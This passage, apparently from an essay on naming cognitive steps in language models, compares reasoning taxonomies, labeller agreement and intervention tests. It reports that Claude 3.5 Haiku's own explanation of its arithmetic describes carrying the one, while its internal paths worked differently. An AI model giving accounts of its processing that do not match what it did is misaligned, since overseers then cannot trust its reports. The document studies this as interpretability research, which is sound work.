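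GPT-4.1 marked where each element occurs in 192,212 written solutions, known as traces. Most came from 16 text models, and the rest came from an audio model and a curated collection of solutions to image problems. Li and colleagues also collected 1,346 human traces by recording people thinking aloud as they solved 30 problems. They had 15 of the text models solve the same problems.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, used a different list, with seventeen categories grouped under analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. They applied it to 277,534 steps from mathematical solutions, mostly by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They labelled 9,841 steps themselves and used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. A search procedure had improved Gemini's prompt by comparing Gemini's labels with theirs.

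The steps that Chen and colleagues call atomic are paragraphs. About 82 per cent of paragraphs received exactly one label. Splitting a sample of the solutions into sentences instead produced 1.63 times as many steps, but the main patterns stayed broadly the same. The researchers don't claim that their categories are the only way to divide a model's reasoning.

The two lists divide reasoning differently. Chen and colleagues give an example of a step that checks whether a formula produces the area stated in the problem. They label it "self-monitoring evaluation", which covers any review of the reasoning so far. Li and colleagues separate verification, which checks a particular step, from evaluation, which judges whether the whole approach is working. Chen and colleagues separate deduction from guessing the best explanation for an observation, and Li and colleagues' list has no separate entry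 for either. Someone could apply both lists consistently to the same text and get two different sets of parts.

Finer categories can still carry more information. When Chen and colleagues merged their seventeen categories into the five groups, suggestions as a whole were about equally common in correct and incorrect solutions. But two types of suggestion in the original list, forming a hypothesis and recalling an analogy, were more common in incorrect solutions. This favors the finer list for predicting errors, but it doesn't show that either list matches what happens inside the model.

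### What agreement between labellers shows

Researchers usually check labels by having two labellers work on the same text. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two labellers agree on 90 per cent of steps and would agree on 60 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

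Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.811 between Gemini and the human labels when they pool all the decisions. It falls to 0.594 when every category counts equally, because agreement is lower for rare categories. These include finding the cause of an error and considering what would have happened otherwise, which are central to the paper's findings about reflection. Both figures may be too high, because the human labellers started from the automated tool's labels and corrected them where necessary. People who see a plausible label first may be less likely to choose another.

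The researchers also checked whether human and machine labels lead to the same conclusions. For the four categories behind their main findings, the difference between correct and incorrect solutions in the machine labels fell within the range estimated from the human labels. But the human labels cover only 30 solutions and all four ranges include zero, so these labels are also consistent with no difference and offer little independent support for the findings. For reviewing earlier information, for example, the machine estimate is +0.011 and the human range runs from −0.067 to +0.094.

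Li and colleagues report an agreement of 0.593 on a different measure, but that was for a separate task in which two people and GPT-4.1 labelled research papers. To develop the instructions for labelling traces, two people scored a small set of human solutions and then reviewed GPT-4.1's labels over several rounds.

Perfect agreement among readers would show only that a label is clear to them. Everyone who saw the results of the Donkey Kong experiment would agree about which transistors stopped only that game when disabled, but they could all be wrong about what those transistors do.

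### Categories borrowed from human psychology

Li and colleagues found that models use nearly all the elements that people use. After adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces, while two meta-cognitive controls, self-awareness and awareness of context, were more common in people's. The comparison is not entirely fair because people were speaking, and the researchers acknowledge that speakers often leave familiar steps unsaid.

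An element may not mean the same thing in people and models. Self-awareness, which includes remarks about not being good at this type of problem, made up a larger share of people's reasoning in incorrect solutions than in correct ones, by 4.5 percentage points. In models, the share was about half a point smaller in incorrect solutions. The label picks out similar sentences in both groups, but those sentences are a sign of trouble only in people.

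Logical coherence shows a similar gap. On a scale from 0 to 2, people scored 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong, while the difference for models was only about 0.2. Li and colleagues suggest that models may write consistent text by default, even when their reasoning has failed.

Other categories transfer better. Twelve elements, including breaking a problem into parts and reasoning forward from known facts, were significantly more common in the correct solutions of both groups. Li and colleagues think these may reflect what the problems require of any solver. If so, the elements are useful for describing the task, but two systems can meet the same requirement with different internal parts, as the networks for modular addition did.

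Models' verification scores also fell more than people's on open-ended problems. Scores on case analyses with no fixed solution were lower than on story problems with a definite answer, by 0.76 for models and 0.16 for people. Li and colleagues link this to training that rewards models for answers a computer can check. If they are right, "verification" in a model's text may be a habit tied to particular kinds of problem rather than a general ability to check its work.

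### Checks that rarely change anything

Verification has the fairly clear purpose of catching errors. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues looked at what two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, wrote after reaching an answer. Both often added a paragraph double-checking it.

These checks corrected five of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, and all five corrections concerned the format. QwQ's checks corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little new information. "Self-monitoring" is therefore a poor description of what these passages accomplish, even though they read that way.

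The self-monitoring label was more informative for MiniMax-M2, a newer model, where it was more common in correct solutions. A label that fits both models' text equally well may therefore mark useful checking in one model and repetition in the other.

Chen and colleagues also tried to make reflection more effective. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut off the text after that answer. They then prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model corrected 43 of the 62 answers.

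The models could therefore often find their mistakes. But the researchers prompted for several kinds of reflection at once and acknowledge that they can't say which one helped. Every case also started with a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same prompt would make a model change a right one.

### Changing a step and letting the model continue

Chen and colleagues tested whether the written steps in a model's solutions matter, using ten questions. They replaced a step with one that was incompatible with it, had the model rewrite the rest of the solution, and recorded whether the answer was still right. They then estimated how necessary each step was, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.41. After they removed the less necessary steps, the average for the remaining steps was 0.88.

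This suggests that much of the text contributes little to the answer, although ten questions are a small sample. A low score may also mean either that the model never relied on the step, or that the step mattered but the test missed this because the model corrected the wrong replacement.

For each type of problem, Li and colleagues looked for a sequence of elements associated with correct answers, then added instructions to follow that sequence to the prompt. Successful solutions to diagnosis problems, for instance, tended to begin by picking out the relevant features, while models most often began reasoning towards an answer straight away. Across 15 models, the instructions raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points on average. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points for the five strongest models and fell by 3.6 for the five weakest.

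The largest gain, 18.8 points for the strongest models, was on dilemmas, which have no correct answer to check against. GPT-4.1 judged responses to such questions by comparing each one with a response by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. Part of the gain could therefore come from responses that resemble Claude's more closely. The researchers compared the instructions with no instructions, so the result doesn't establish that the named elements or their order made the difference. Comparing them with instructions that have the same elements in a different order would be more informative.

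Neither experiment shows that a label matches a part of the network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether written reasoning reflects the computation behind an answer. They point out that existing tests mostly examine the written reasoning as a whole, for example by cutting it short and checking whether the answer changes. They propose testing each kind of element separately, for example by changing the outcome of a verification step and checking whether the answer changes to match.

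Psychologists had the same difficulty with people who think aloud, so they checked people's statements against a separate record of their actions. Bettman and colleagues used a grid that recorded which ratings a person looked at. Someone who claimed to have weighed every flat's location but never opened those cells would be wrong. A language model's activations can serve as the separate record, which is why the clusters in AlgoTrace are more useful than labels on the text alone.

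### The model's own account

A model can also name its own steps when asked how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared such an account with the internal processing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they traced using attribution graphs. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the total while another works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

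When asked how it got the answer, the model gives the method that children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add it to 3 and 5. This method is correct, so a reader can't tell from the explanation that the model used a different one. The explanation is partly right, since both methods involve working out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But carrying the one doesn't correspond to anything in the two paths.

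An experiment could distinguish the two methods by replacing the activity on the exact path with its activity for 36 + 51, where the last digits add to 7. If the model carries the one, there is now nothing to carry, and the answer should be 87. If it combines a last digit with a separate estimate, the estimate is still between 88 and 97, and the answer should be 97, the only number in that range that ends in 7.

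The model's training data presumably included many explanations of how to carry the one, so it can describe that method without any access to its own processing. People can similarly give the textbook reason for a choice they made out of habit. A plausible account is therefore weak evidence of *introspection*, meaning a report that depends on the internal process it describes.

A model's report of how it works is introspection only if the report changes when the process changes. An analyst could disable the path that estimates the total when the model adds, then ask the model again how it adds. If the description stays the same, it comes from general knowledge about arithmetic. If it changes, the analyst still has to rule out that the model noticed its answers getting worse. To check this, the analyst could give a second model the same questions and answers and ask it to guess how the first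 model works. The first model's report would be evidence of introspection only if it described the process better than the second model's guess.

A step can exist even if the model can't report it. The model uses the path that estimates the total but leaves it out of its explanation, so a list of primitives based on self-reports would miss it.

### What would justify a cognitive name

A name like "verification" is justified if it lets people correctly predict what happens when they intervene on the part, including in cases that whoever chose the name hadn't seen. New cases matter because a name can always fit the examples that suggested it. For example, someone who had tested the *find* module only on dogs would have thought "finds objects" was a good name for it.

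Suppose an analyst finds a part of a route-planning model that is active whenever the model checks a total, and calls it the verification part. To test the name, they give the same model a different problem, choosing between three flats with weighted scores of 33 for A, 38 for B and 29 for C. While the model is working, they change B's score in its written reasoning from 38 to 28. If the part verifies, the model should restore the 38 and choose B when the part is intact, but accept the 28 and choose A when it is removed.

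Other names would lead to different predictions. A part that only repeats earlier results would copy the 28, so the model would choose A with or without it. A general arithmetic part would help restore the 38, but removing it should also make the model worse at calculating the scores in the first place. Removing a verification part should leave that ability mostly intact. The analyst should write these predictions down before running the experiment. Ideally, someone who knows only the part's name would make them, because the analyst might unconsciously use other knowledge of the part.

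The test can also show how far a name applies. If the part catches errors in sums but not in logical arguments, the narrower name "checks arithmetic" fits better than "verification" and still describes a cognitive step.

People may have no suitable word for what some parts do. In the networks for modular addition, no single neuron adds or compares anything, but a formula predicts what a group of neurons will do together. Such a group can be a computational primitive, but calling it a cognitive one would require showing what role it plays in reaching a decision.
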